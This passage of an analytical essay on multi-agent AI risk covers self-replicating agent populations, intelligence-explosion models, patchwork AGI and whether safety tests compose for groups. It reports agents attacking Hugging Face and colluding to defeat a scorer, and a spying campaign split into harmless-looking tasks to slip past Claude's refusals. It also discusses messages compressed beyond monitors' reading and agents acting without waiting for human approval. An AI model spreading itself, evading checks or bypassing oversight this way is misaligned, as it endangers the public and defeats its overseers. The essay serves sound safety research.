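The population has N members. A member is an active AI system that can help to add others, and an orchestrator with its subagents counts as one. Time passes in rounds, each as long as a typical attempt to add members. In the simplest case, every member makes its own attempt, which succeeds with probability q and then adds κ new members on average. In the same round, the population loses a fraction μ of its members, for instance because their budgets run out or someone shuts them down. The expected change per round is

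κqN − μN = N(κq − μ)

so the population grows if q is greater than μ/κ. For example, if a tenth of the members disappear each round and a success adds half a member on average, each agent has to succeed more than 20% of the time. The number of agents makes no difference because it multiplies gains and losses equally. If each agent succeeds only 10% of the time, a thousand agents dwindle at the same percentage rate as ten.

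### Growth with cooperation

Suppose that all N members work on one shared attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N). Success adds κ new members for every existing one, so the expected change is N[κp(N) − μ]. The population is still expected to grow only if the success rate is above μ/κ, but p(N) now depends on the population's size.

Crawley and Tanaka derive p(N) by treating the attempt as a search through branching choices. They assume that searching slightly deeper always resolves the same fraction of the cases that would still fail, so the probability of failure falls exponentially with depth. Each further level also multiplies the work by a constant, so depth grows only with the logarithm of the work. Together, these assumptions make the probability of failure fall as a power of the work. If the work is proportional to the number of agents, then

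p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−b)

where N_ref is a group size that someone has tested, p_ref is the success rate at that size, and b measures the gain from cooperation. Each doubling of the population multiplies the probability of failure by 2^(−b). Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical size:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/b)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the population needs a success rate above 20% to grow, and b is 0.035. Each doubling of the number of agents removes 2.4% of the remaining failures. The success rate rises to 12.2% with 32 agents, 14.3% with 64, 16.3% with 128, 18.3% with 256 and 20.3% with 512. It crosses 20% at 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested groups of at most 16 agents would see only shrinking populations, although a population of 500 copies of the same model would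 grow.

A group of agents can have a critical size even if it accomplishes only as much as one agent could with the same total budget, which is a tie on the equal-budget test. The formula depends only on how much useful work the population does.

The formula also gives groups a lower chance of success than the one for repeated attempts. If it holds for a single agent, that agent succeeds 0.8% of the time. If 27 such agents made independent attempts and any one success benefited them all, they would reach a 20% chance of success. A value of 0.035 for b therefore implies that the agents mostly fail in the same cases.

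In another respect, the formula strongly favors the agents. For any b above zero, p(N) approaches 100% as N grows, so a large enough group almost always succeeds, however weak its members are. This comes close to assuming the claim about weak agents that the model is supposed to support. If 85% of attempts were impossible for a group of any size, the success rate could never exceed 15%, and in the example even a group of a million agents would shrink.

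### How far the critical size can move

A small b makes the critical size very sensitive to the other numbers. The first four rows below are Crawley and Tanaka's results, and the last two follow from their formula.

| Change to the example | Sizes at which the population grows |
|---|---|
| None | Above about 463 |
| Work grows as N^0.72 | Above about 1,714 |
| Work levels off, on a scale of 1,500 agents | Above about 550 |
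| Work peaks at 1,500 agents, then falls | Between about 761 and 2,610 |
| Agents disappear half again as fast | Above about 21,000 |
| 16 agents succeed 15% of the time | Above about 90 |

In the second row, agents duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number increases the useful work by only 65%. This correction applies if b describes the gain from additional work. An estimate of b based on comparing groups of different sizes already includes the duplication, so the correction would count it twice.

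The third row describes a bottleneck, such as an orchestrator or a shared channel with limited capacity. With this bottleneck, a population of any size can do at most about 94 times the work of 16 agents. With b at 0.035, the success rate levels off at about 23%, which is still enough for growth. If b is about 0.026 or lower, the success rate never rises above 20%, so there is no critical size.

Congestion could do the same if adding agents eventually reduces the total work, as it seemed to in the Flag Game. In the example, it rules out growth at any size if b is below about 0.033. With b at 0.035, a population that got past 761 would grow towards 2,610 and stay near that size. Crawley and Tanaka note that this applies only if the agents can't avoid the congestion. If the surplus agents could sit idle or form separate groups, the total work would level off instead of falling.

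The last two rows show that the critical size depends heavily on defence and on the individual model. If agents disappear 50% faster, the population needs a success rate of 30% instead of 20%, and the critical size becomes about 45 times as large. A modest improvement in the model, which raises the success rate with 16 agents from 10% to 15%, reduces the critical size by four fifths.

### Three points on a curve

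The only measurements that Crawley and Tanaka fit come from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). It compares 1, 4 and 16 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of exploiting known software vulnerabilities, and on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. The score rose from 71.2% with one agent to 74.3% with four on SEC-Bench Pro, and from 90.4% to 92.2% on BrowseComp.

Crawley and Tanaka estimated b separately for five settings of reasoning effort. On web search, b ranged from 0.328 at the lowest effort to 0.113 at the highest, which suggests that agents gain less from cooperating when each one already reasons for longer. But on the security benchmark, where b ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, it was highest at the highest effort.

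These groups passed the best-member test by a few points, but they also used more computation. According to the fits, 16 agents generated about 4.5 times as many tokens as one agent on the security benchmark and 7.4 times as many on web search. OpenAI describes parallel agents as a way to get better and faster results by using more tokens. The scores therefore provide little evidence about whether the groups would pass the equal-budget test.

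Three points cannot establish the shape of a curve, and only two of them test the formula, because the single-agent score fixes where each curve starts. A curve that levels off on a scale of 1,500 agents would look almost identical to the formula's up to 16 agents. OpenAI reports neither the number of trials nor the margins of error, so it is hard to tell real differences in b from noise. Even if the formula were right, the range of b on the security benchmark would put the critical size in the example anywhere from 88 to about 1,780.

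There are hints that the gains slow as more agents are added. If OpenAI's two security scores come from the same effort setting, the step from one agent to four gives a b of 0.082, higher than any of the fits that include 16 agents. In that case, the gain from four to 16 was smaller than the formula would predict from the first step. In the much larger Agensh runs on pandoc, b is 0.061 for the first 128 agents and 0.042 for the increase from 128 to 1,024.

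Neither benchmark tests whether agents can add to their own population, and a single agent succeeds at both far more often than the 10% in the example. Crawley and Tanaka therefore treat the fits as a check that the data do not contradict their model. They contrast the 16 agents in these tests with the roughly 10,000 that OpenAI has run at once, a difference of more than nine doublings.

### Losses, resources and defenders

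Crawley and Tanaka assume that an agent's chance of disappearing doesn't depend on the size of the population. But a larger population is probably easier to notice, and small changes in the loss rate have a large effect in this model. In the example, each doubling of the population adds about two percentage points to the success rate. If each doubling also made agents a tenth more likely to disappear, the success rate they needed would rise about as fast, and their actual rate would never reach it. The loss rate could also fall as the population grew if members protected each other, as the goldfish did, and then the critical size would be lower.

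Losses may not be steady, either. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment.

The assumption of unlimited resources is less of a problem than it sounds, even though computing power would eventually run out and stop the growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) makes the general point that a growth model can fit well for a while even if some limit later ends the growth. If there were room for 100,000 agents, a population of 500 could still grow. Scarcity would remove the threshold only if it began to limit growth below the critical size.

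A less obvious assumption is that a success adds members in proportion to the existing population. If each success instead made room for a fixed number of new agents, doubling the population from 16 to 32 would raise the chance of success by about a fifth but halve the gain per member from each success. Larger populations would therefore do worse than smaller ones, and cooperation would create no threshold.

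Defenders in the model do not learn, so the success rate depends on the number of agents but not on how often they have tried before. Real defenders would repair what the agents had exploited and watch for the next attempt. How much this helps depends on how quickly they react. With a loss of 10% per round and a gain of half a member per success, a population of 926, twice the critical size, grows by about 1% per round. Growth just above the threshold is therefore slower per round than the word "takeoff" suggests, but defenders would still have little time to react if a round takes minutes.

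Luck also matters, because the equation describes the average over many possible histories. At the critical size, one attempt in five succeeds. In five rounds with one success, the population multiplies by 1.4 once and by 0.9 four times, which leaves it 8% smaller. Rare runs of several successes keep the average population constant. A population somewhat above the critical size can therefore easily shrink, and one below it can grow past it with luck.

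### A limit on parallel research

In the ecological model, more agents obtain still more agents. An intelligence explosion is a different loop, in which AI systems do research that improves AI. Economists usually describe research with an equation that Ord sets out as

rate of progress = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most one, allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. The β, unrelated to the b above, allows for ideas that get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and A measures how efficiently they use the chips, then L grows in proportion to A. The rate of progress becomes proportional to A^(1+λ−β), and progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

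This equation implies that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor however many researchers there already are. If λ is one half, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

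Trammell adds to the equation a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at once. The ceiling is set by the available tools and methods of coordination, which Trammell calls "parallelization technology", giving Anthropic's agent teams as an example. Useful effort is the lower of the available effort and this ceiling. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual conclusions hold. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology advances, there is a slower explosion. If it rises only fast enough to keep growth exponential, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

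As a simple example, suppose that λ is 0.8, β is 0.4, and the ceiling limits research. If the ceiling rises in proportion to A, the rate of progress is proportional to A^1.4, the same as without a ceiling. If it rises as A^0.75, the exponent falls to 1.2, and if it rises as A^0.5, the exponent is 1 and growth is only exponential.

There are two reasons to expect such a ceiling. The first is that some steps have to wait for others, as in Chai's simulations. More chips allow more experiments but do not shorten any of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a growing population of AI researchers might do the easily divided work first, then have little left to do but wait for experiments that must run one after another. The second reason is that researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work and then combine what they find. Trammell adds that copies of one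 model share their biases, and a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

AI researchers also have the advantage of sharing knowledge easily, so Trammell thinks replacing human researchers with them could raise the ceiling a great deal, though only once. Developers might also learn to make AI teams more diverse than human ones. Each AI system could become a better researcher too, which would speed up progress without adding researchers. Trammell therefore still thinks an explosion is probable once AI automates research, and mainly doubts that existing models can forecast when it would come.

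Ord identifies a related limit in how long each round of the loop takes, from one AI system to its improved successor. If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. If no round can take less than a month, there are at most 12 a year, and capability cannot become infinite in finite time, however much each round adds. It could still grow faster than exponentially, which might be dangerous enough. Adding agents eases this limit only if it shortens the rounds.

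### A trigger and a bottleneck

In Crawley and Tanaka's model, the number of agents can trigger growth, while in Trammell's, the difficulty of using large numbers of agents can hold progress back. Naam's argument that adding agents mostly makes work faster is closer to Trammell's. Both models could be right, because they set different requirements for a group. The population in the ecological example has to do about 29 times as much useful work as 16 agents to reach a 20% success rate, while an intelligence explosion needs useful research effort to keep rising.

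A ceiling could therefore slow or prevent an intelligence explosion without removing the critical population size. The ecological example with a bottleneck has such a ceiling, and its critical size rises only from 463 to about 550. To prevent growth altogether, the ceiling would have to be below 29 times the work of 16 agents, or defenders would have to raise the required success rate above the maximum of 23%.

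The usual research equation and the formula for p(N) share the assumption that enough weak agents can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can do. Greater efficiency provides more research labour only for the tasks AI can already do. If AI becomes more capable, it can do more of the tasks, but a fixed stock of chips then has to cover them all. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone therefore requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough.

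When Tadepalli estimated the model from recent AI progress, an explosion occurred in 49% of simulations. An explosion required each kind of improvement to score above one, and the central estimates were 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of simulations, so a shortage of AI labour is more likely to prevent an explosion than tasks that AI cannot do. The model allows for duplicated research but puts no ceiling on how much labour can be useful at once, so this result does not contradict Trammell. A binding ceiling would presumably lower the 49%.

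Better data on how useful work grows with the number of agents would help test both models. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, for a fixed time to find the size at which additional agents mostly duplicate work. Crawley and Tanaka want similar measurements on security tasks, made in controlled environments and repeated for each new generation of models. The NanoGPT results could not replace the security tests, because the gain from cooperation varies widely between tasks. At the lowest effort setting, Crawley and Tanaka's estimate of b was 13 times as high for web search as for security.

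## Which parts of the single-superintelligence picture the evidence changes

The single-superintelligence picture combines several claims, and evidence about groups can weaken one of them without affecting the others. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who did most to develop the picture, rely on five premises:

1. *Danger begins when one system passes human ability.* Bostrom's "takeoff" starts when a machine matches an ordinary adult who has the usual technological aids.
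2. *The system grows by improving itself.* Bostrom calls the point at which a machine's further progress comes mainly from its own actions "the crossover".
3. *It has one set of goals.* In a debate in 2008, Yudkowsky imagined an AI with a random utility function (a rule that scores possible futures) turning galaxies into paperclips.
4. *It gains a decisive lead.* Bostrom thought that, unless projects collaborated extensively beforehand, one of them would probably get far enough ahead to control the world.
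5. *People can locate its arrival.* Yudkowsky wrote that a good future requires careful crafting of "the first superintelligence", which assumes that there will be a particular machine to craft.

The picture could still hold without some of these. Yudkowsky said he had many separate reasons to expect a sudden jump in capability, and that they didn't all have to be true.

### A general model or a general group

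If agents that are each less capable than a human can surpass human ability together, danger could begin while every model on the market still looks limited. Tomašev and colleagues think patchwork AGI could arise this way, largely for economic reasons. Businesses want cheap specialists, and even if general frontier models became much cheaper, a specialist might still cost slightly less for its own task. Knowledge of what people need is also scattered across the economy, and they expect a market of agents to respond to it better than one central model could. AGI would then be a "state of affairs", an economy of agents in which people mainly direct the work and check the results.

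How soon this could happen depends on how much it costs to connect agents. Standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent help agents find and use each other's skills. If connecting agents stays expensive, the network stays sparse, but if connecting them becomes almost free, the network could grow faster than people build safeguards for it. The change could also be sudden, because a better orchestrator might make the same agents far more capable. The network could also include people. If the agents set the objectives and hire people only for narrow jobs, such as physical work, Tomašev and colleagues still count the network as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

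The claim that no model was close to being general was supported by evidence that is now out of date. Most models could not then complete software tasks that take a person three hours, but by late 2026, leading models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A network of weak specialists can become general first only if individual models stay limited for long enough, and they are improving quickly. Companies will still want cheap specialists, so the economic argument remains a good reason to expect many groups of agents, but it is no longer a good reason to expect a group to be general before any single model is.

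Another problem is that a patchwork able to do everything a person can would need an orchestrator, an agent that can understand an unfamiliar task, divide it up, choose suitable specialists and notice when their results are wrong. An agent that could do this for every kind of task would already be close to general. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network might manage without an orchestrator if agents borrowed or bought skills from each other. The agents on MoltBook could have shared their skills and mostly didn't, although they had little to gain from it.

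Genewein and colleagues avoid both problems because their multi-agent path to superintelligence starts with AGIs rather than weak specialists. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of such agents, each running far faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. These agents would also be easier to organise than people. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly, without the layers of managers that human companies need.

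Such numbers may become affordable. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Multiplying these rates and rounding down gives a tenfold increase each year. If that lasted a decade, developers could run ten billion copies for every one they can run today. But this is only about 33 doublings, which would limit the total gain if each doubling adds as little as it did in the pandoc runs.

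The evidence supports a smaller change to the premise than the patchwork hypothesis proposes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't have to surpass people in every field. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues more generally that people can lose control of fairly limited systems if they deploy enough of them or connect them to important decisions. The threshold for danger therefore depends on the number of agents and how they work together, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model of a critical population size. But the agents in the attack ran strong models, and no experiment has shown that many weak ones could do the same.

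### Improvement without a self-improving machine

Yudkowsky expected a machine to improve by rewriting its own code. Eric Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI could improve AI without any system modifying itself. He treats AI development as a collection of tasks, such as working out what a client wants, proposing a design, testing it, and upgrading it after release. Developers can automate these tasks one at a time. Each one they automate makes it quicker to automate others, so AI technology as a whole improves faster and faster.

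Drexler calls the result Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. No single service in it has to be generally intelligent. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), he writes that "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". When a new task comes up, the development services build a system that can do it, so the collection as a whole can learn to do anything.

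Drexler's favourite example is translation. A superhuman translator might need a deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but each of its tasks is to turn one text into another. It has no use for more money or a longer life. Drexler concluded that even very high intelligence doesn't require open-ended goals. He also thought that developers would have little reason to build self-modifying agents, because they would be harder to build than services and would offer nothing extra. He still saw risks in services, since criminals could use them and they could help someone build a dangerous agent.

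Drexler's view of incentives looks mistaken so far. A single general language model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions, and companies have put great effort into agents that pursue a goal for hours or days. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued before Drexler's report that integrated agents would outcompete collections of services, because a system that chooses for itself what to look up, compute and try next should learn and achieve more than one that waits for instructions.

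Drexler looks more accurate about where growth comes from. Genewein and colleagues give examples of AI that already helps to improve AI, including programs that search for better network designs and systems that help design chips. In these cases, people and several AI systems improve the technology together. Genewein and colleagues also distinguish three loops that could speed up progress:

- AI systems produce better code and designs for their successors.
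- They produce tools, proofs and notes that save later systems work.
- They divide up their work, which frees resources for more members, who can then specialise further.

Yudkowsky's self-rewriting machine is an extreme case of gains from better code and designs. OpenAI's agents had a message board where newcomers could build on earlier research, which was a small example of gains from useful notes. The evidence for gains from specialisation is weak.

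These loops could be just as fast as a self-improving machine, though they don't require one. They give people more places to watch and intervene, and Drexler thinks people could supervise how AI is applied without slowing basic research. But if a company let thousands of copies of a model design the next model with little supervision, the process would differ from self-improvement mostly in name.

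### One project or the whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, accepted that machines would eventually do almost all mental work better than people. But he doubted that one project, with a tiny share of the world's resources, could go in a few weeks from being weaker than a single person to being able to take over the world. He compared believers in a lone superintelligence to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that industry is coming and imagines that one blacksmith will create it. Hanson thought intelligence consists of many useful modules, so no single discovery can improve all of it. He also argued that a project that kept its discoveries secret would lose the income from selling them.

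Yudkowsky expected a leading AI to stay ahead because differently designed AIs would find it hard to share improvements. He pointed out that the AI programs of 2008 shared hardly any of what they knew. He thought sharing with people would be harder still, because an AI that thought far faster than a human would not spend what felt like a year explaining an idea to get a slow and probably wrong answer. He also warned that growth might leave no time to react. He compared it to a nuclear pile that has passed a certain point, where neutron output can double in a tenth of a second even if k, the growth factor, is only 1.0006.

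They also disagreed about whether a large number of workers can replace fast ones. Hanson favoured simple economic models that combine the number of workers and their hours, training and speed of thought into a single quantity of labour. Yudkowsky replied with an old joke among software managers, that nine women can't have a baby in one month, and argued that a hundred times as many people would achieve much less than the original number given a hundred times as many years.

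Hanson answered that hundreds of researchers had spent decades testing the economists' models, while Yudkowsky's ideas were new and untested. Yudkowsky replied that past data fit many different models. Nobody has seen, for example, how fast chips improve when the researchers themselves run on the latest chips.

Experiments with AI groups favour Yudkowsky's view on the value of adding more agents. Ord, for example, estimated that extra agents help less than spending the same computation on a single agent. This strengthens the single-superintelligence picture, because many ordinary agents are then a poor substitute for one that can think for much longer.

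Hanson's side of the argument looks stronger on sharing between AI systems. Models from rival companies have improved each other's programs, in Sakana AI's puzzles and in the group of five small models. They can do this because they all read and write the same languages, which was not true of AI programs in 2008. But text carries only part of what a model has learned. Genewein and colleagues note that systems with the same design can also share the changes that training makes to them. Copies of one model could therefore learn from each other more easily than rivals could learn from them, which might help them keep a lead.

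No developer has a decisive lead yet. The recent achievements that Genewein and colleagues list, such as a proof about fluids and faster algorithms, come from several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a group of agents that costs $5 million to run today would cost about $1,200 or less in six years. Today's advantages should therefore spread quickly. But the leading developer's budget would also buy more computing, and the larger group of agents might still win a direct contest.

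This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because he was mainly predicting what would happen once AI did the research. He also became less definite about whether growth would happen within one project or across the whole economy, which he presents as a question in *New report*, the outline of his 2013 work on the intelligence explosion.

### Many general minds

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed CAIS with Drexler over several months. His *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) was sceptical of many of its conclusions. Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* (2020) described a different kind of group, whose members are fairly similar and may begin as copies of one system. Each member is generally intelligent, so it can take on different roles, and each might have ambitious goals of its own. In his view, humanity resembles such a collective, because millions of humans who built on each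 other's knowledge were intelligent enough to take over the world from chimpanzees, though no single human was.

Ngo compared this collective with a single AGI able to do the same amount of intellectual work. He thought the single system would probably be more efficient because training fits all of its parts together, and that a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary collaborators for the same reason. The collective would be more flexible because it could change its own rules for working together, as the agents at OpenAI did when they invented mailboxes and the agents on pandoc did when they revised their procedure for merging code. But Donald Hobson, commenting on Ngo's essay, saw no reason to assume that an AI's internal structure is hard to change just because a human brain's is.

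A collective might be easier to understand, because its members have to send each other messages that people can read. Ngo suggested limiting how much they can send. Hobson objected that agents under such a limit would compress their messages until the messages looked like noise. OpenAI's agents already abbreviated their messages heavily, although investigators could still reconstruct much of what the agents had done.

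Giving a collective new goals could be harder than retraining a single system on a new objective, because when a group does badly, it is difficult to tell which member was responsible. Ngo describes a case from earlier research in which an agent that starts learning a new skill gets in the way of the others, so the group's reward falls and the agent learns to stop trying.

Ngo is least certain about whether a collective would pursue goals as strongly as a single system. Its members might work towards different goals, but competition between them could also push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour, just as competition between companies makes humanity more dangerous to chimpanzees. He concludes that it is unclear which would be safer if developers trained both in the same way.

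Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked what Ngo meant by "safer". Ngo answered that the main arguments for danger depend on properties such as strong goals, so weaker goals should reduce the risk. Dai disagreed because he saw many separate arguments for danger and thought most kinds of AGI would probably be unsafe. Ngo replied that hardly anyone had examined most of those other arguments critically. Ngo's original point is convincing for the single-superintelligence picture, which depends on strong goals, but it doesn't address harms that no agent intends.

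### When a group has goals of its own

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a group such as a company can have beliefs and aims that differ from its members'. Tomašev et al. and Genewein et al. both use this idea and give the example of a fully automated company.

A group's view can differ from its members' views. Suppose three agents run a company that launches a product only if it is both safe and profitable. One agent thinks the product is both, another thinks it is safe but unprofitable, and the third thinks it is profitable but unsafe. If they voted on whether to launch, they would reject the product two to one. But if they vote on each condition separately, majorities find the product safe and profitable, so the company launches it. The decision follows logically from the views the company adopted by vote, even though most of its members think the decision is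 wrong.

This evidence shows that a group can reach its own conclusions, but not yet that it has goals. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) offer a test that depends only on behaviour. A group is a collective agent if treating it as one rational decision-maker with a goal correctly predicts what it does. The group needs neither a leader nor members who share the goal.

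The main example is a common two-part design for learning systems. An "actor" chooses actions, and a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's goal is to maximize predicted reward, and the critic's goal is to predict accurately, so neither has the goal of maximizing actual reward. But if the critic predicts well, the action with the highest predicted reward also has the highest actual reward, so the pair behaves like a single agent whose goal is to maximize reward.

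The formal definition has two safeguards against seeing goals everywhere:

- The goal has to explain behaviour in every situation the model covers, including situations that an experimenter creates by changing one part of the system.
- The supposed agent has to behave differently in at least two situations. Otherwise a stone would count as an agent that is equally satisfied with every outcome.

Under this test, a team of copies that all work on one assigned problem is clearly a collective agent, at least while the task lasts. If someone blocks one approach, the team tries another. Hobson suggested testing whether a system is one AI or many by cutting the cables between two halves and seeing whether each half still pursues a goal. The team would count as many systems on his test, though it is one agent on Jørgensen and colleagues'. The team's goal matters more than its physical connections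 for predicting what it will do next. Such a team also counts as a single system under Yudkowsky's use of "agencies" and under the definition of superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI*, which allows for millions of instances.

Copies do not automatically share an aim, however. Almost all the agents on OpenAI's message board ran the same model, but each had its own task and score. They came to work together because they faced the same obstacle, the scorer. For several days, an observer could have predicted much of what the group did by assuming that it wanted to get past the scorer. For example, hundreds of agents dropped other projects because Hugging Face seemed to offer clues. The same assumption helps explain why some agents gave up their own runs for an experiment.

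I would not take this as proof of a distinct group goal, though.

Most members had their own reasons to get past the scorer, and many volunteers had little left to lose. To test whether self-interest explains the help they gave, an experimenter could solve the problem for half of the agents and see whether they kept helping the others.

Jørgensen and colleagues say that their definition doesn't capture everything philosophers mean by agency, and whether something counts as an agent under it can depend on what counts as rational. Their approach also allows for degrees of agency, and they use it to measure how far different voting systems turn a set of voters into one agent. This suits AI groups, which may act on a common goal in some situations and fail to do so in others.

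Drexler's claim that a system of agents need not pursue any single goal is compatible with all this. Suppose ten trading agents share a resource. Using one more unit earns an agent $1 but does $2 of damage, split equally among all ten. The agent gains 80 cents and the group loses $1, so every agent keeps using more. Someone who assumed the group was maximising its total profit would predict the opposite. The premise that a group has one set of goals therefore holds for some groups and fails for others, and the number of agents does not determine which.

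### Noticing that it has arrived

A developer who builds a single very capable machine knows where it is and can examine it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival. They propose looking for a network that routinely solves problems none of its members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. Observers could track the hardest tasks the best groups complete and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They could also look for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information, which Tomašev and colleagues call "intelligence cores". If the change is gradual, the trend may be more informative than any fixed threshold.

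The main criterion is the best-member test applied to many fields, so it has the same weakness. Copies of one model with a verifier could meet it in many fields just by making more attempts. That may not matter to someone assessing whether a group is dangerous, but it would be misleading to call the result a new kind of mind.

Looking for clusters requires somebody who can see the messages. OpenAI had records of everything its agents wrote, but the people who responded to the problem in early July still did not realise how significant the message boards were. If the agents had belonged to ten companies, each company would have had only part of the record. But one company controlled all the systems that OpenAI's agents ran on, and investigators established when and where the group formed. People can therefore still locate some groups, even if they notice them late.

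### Three different threats

"Many agents" can refer to at least three threats, which differ in how much of the single-superintelligence picture still applies to them.

| Threat | What holds the group together | What remains of the picture | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated copies | One model and a common aim | One set of goals, a possible decisive lead, and often a known location | Very large research runs and the attack on Hugging Face |
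| Organised mixed group | An orchestrator or an agreed division of work | One set of goals, usually the organiser's | Modest gains on puzzles and programming tasks |
| Undirected economy | Prices and competition | Very little | Mostly predictions |

Coordinated copies of one model are close to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared. Tomašev and colleagues note that such copies should have fewer conflicts with each other, which makes the group more effective. Sharing a model also means that a flaw in its goals is probably present in every copy, so if one copy acts on it, the others can't be relied on to resist. The developer may be able to stop all the copies at once if they are still on its own computers.

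In an organised mixed group, the organiser matters most. The organiser could be a criminal who combines models from several companies, or an orchestrator that hires other agents without telling them what the work is for. Most members could be harmless and unaware of the aim. No single developer controls them all, and stopping one member would achieve little if the organiser can easily replace it. So far, mixed groups have achieved less than large teams of copies, but researchers have tested them on a much smaller scale.

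An undirected economy could do harm even if every agent did what its owner wanted. Genewein and colleagues imagine markets of agents whose overall behaviour no participant understands. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people might hand over one decision after another until their institutions depended on AI. They add that this would be a permanent loss of control only if people also lost every realistic way to reverse it. People who can still replace the agents or refuse to use them have not permanently lost control.

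Predictions of this last threat need the most additional evidence, because any step from delegation to permanent loss of control might not happen. The single-superintelligence picture is also least useful for this threat, because someone could identify every powerful agent in such an economy, confirm that none has the goal of taking over, and still miss the problem.

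## Whether safety tests of one system hold for a group

Developers mostly test AI models one at a time. The results apply to a group only if the tested property *composes*, which means that a group has it whenever every member has it. Being light enough to lift doesn't compose, because a machine made of parts that one person can lift may be too heavy for anyone to lift. Several properties that safety tests look for also seem not to compose.

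### Abilities that no member has

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warned that groups of agents could develop dangerous abilities or goals that no single member has. In their example from chemistry, one narrow system plans research, another predicts the properties of molecules, and a third works out how to make them. Someone who tested each system separately might find nothing alarming, but the three together could design dangerous compounds by trial and error. Hammond and colleagues called such possibilities speculative, and in early 2025 they knew of no group of advanced AI agents that acted as an agent in its own right. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 came at least close to being such a group.

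Hammond and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Jones and colleagues showing that people can misuse combinations of models that each seem safe alone. Anderson describes a real case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group known as GTG-1002 had Claude divide a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. The case is weak evidence that groups gain new abilities, since one Claude agent might have managed the whole campaign. But it does show a safeguard failing in a group. An agent can refuse a request that it recognises as harmful, but the agents doing the work were given only the harmless-looking pieces.

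Developers could run more of their tests on groups. In August 2026, Anderson found only two examples of this in system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. One was a set of basic tests for Claude Opus 5, and the other was Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents compete to make money. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents from different companies will meet, so the companies may have to test them together, which commercial secrecy makes difficult. There are also many possible groups to test, since five different models can be chosen from 20 in 15,504 ways. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also cites an experiment in which changing the order of the agents substantially altered the group's decisions, even though the models and prompts stayed the same.

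### Two agents and an off switch

Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that it does not always compose. They start from an earlier model with one agent, which can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide. The agent is unsure how much the action is worth to the person. The person knows the value, u, but makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

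e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

where a larger β means more mistakes. Waiting has the advantage that the person will probably block a harmful action, and the drawback that they may block a good one. If the agent's beliefs about u follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, waiting is the best choice exactly when μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. An uncertain agent therefore asks, and a confident one does not.

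Now suppose that two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ and β both equal to one. The threshold is then 0.5, so either agent would wait if the other were switched off. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Agrawal and colleagues calculate what each agent expects from every combination of choices (Agent 1's expectation comes first):

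| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents wait, each expects about 0.4. But Agent 1 can then do slightly better by acting, and once it acts, Agent 2 does better by acting too. Neither gains by going back to waiting, so both launch their campaigns without asking, even though each would expect more if both waited.

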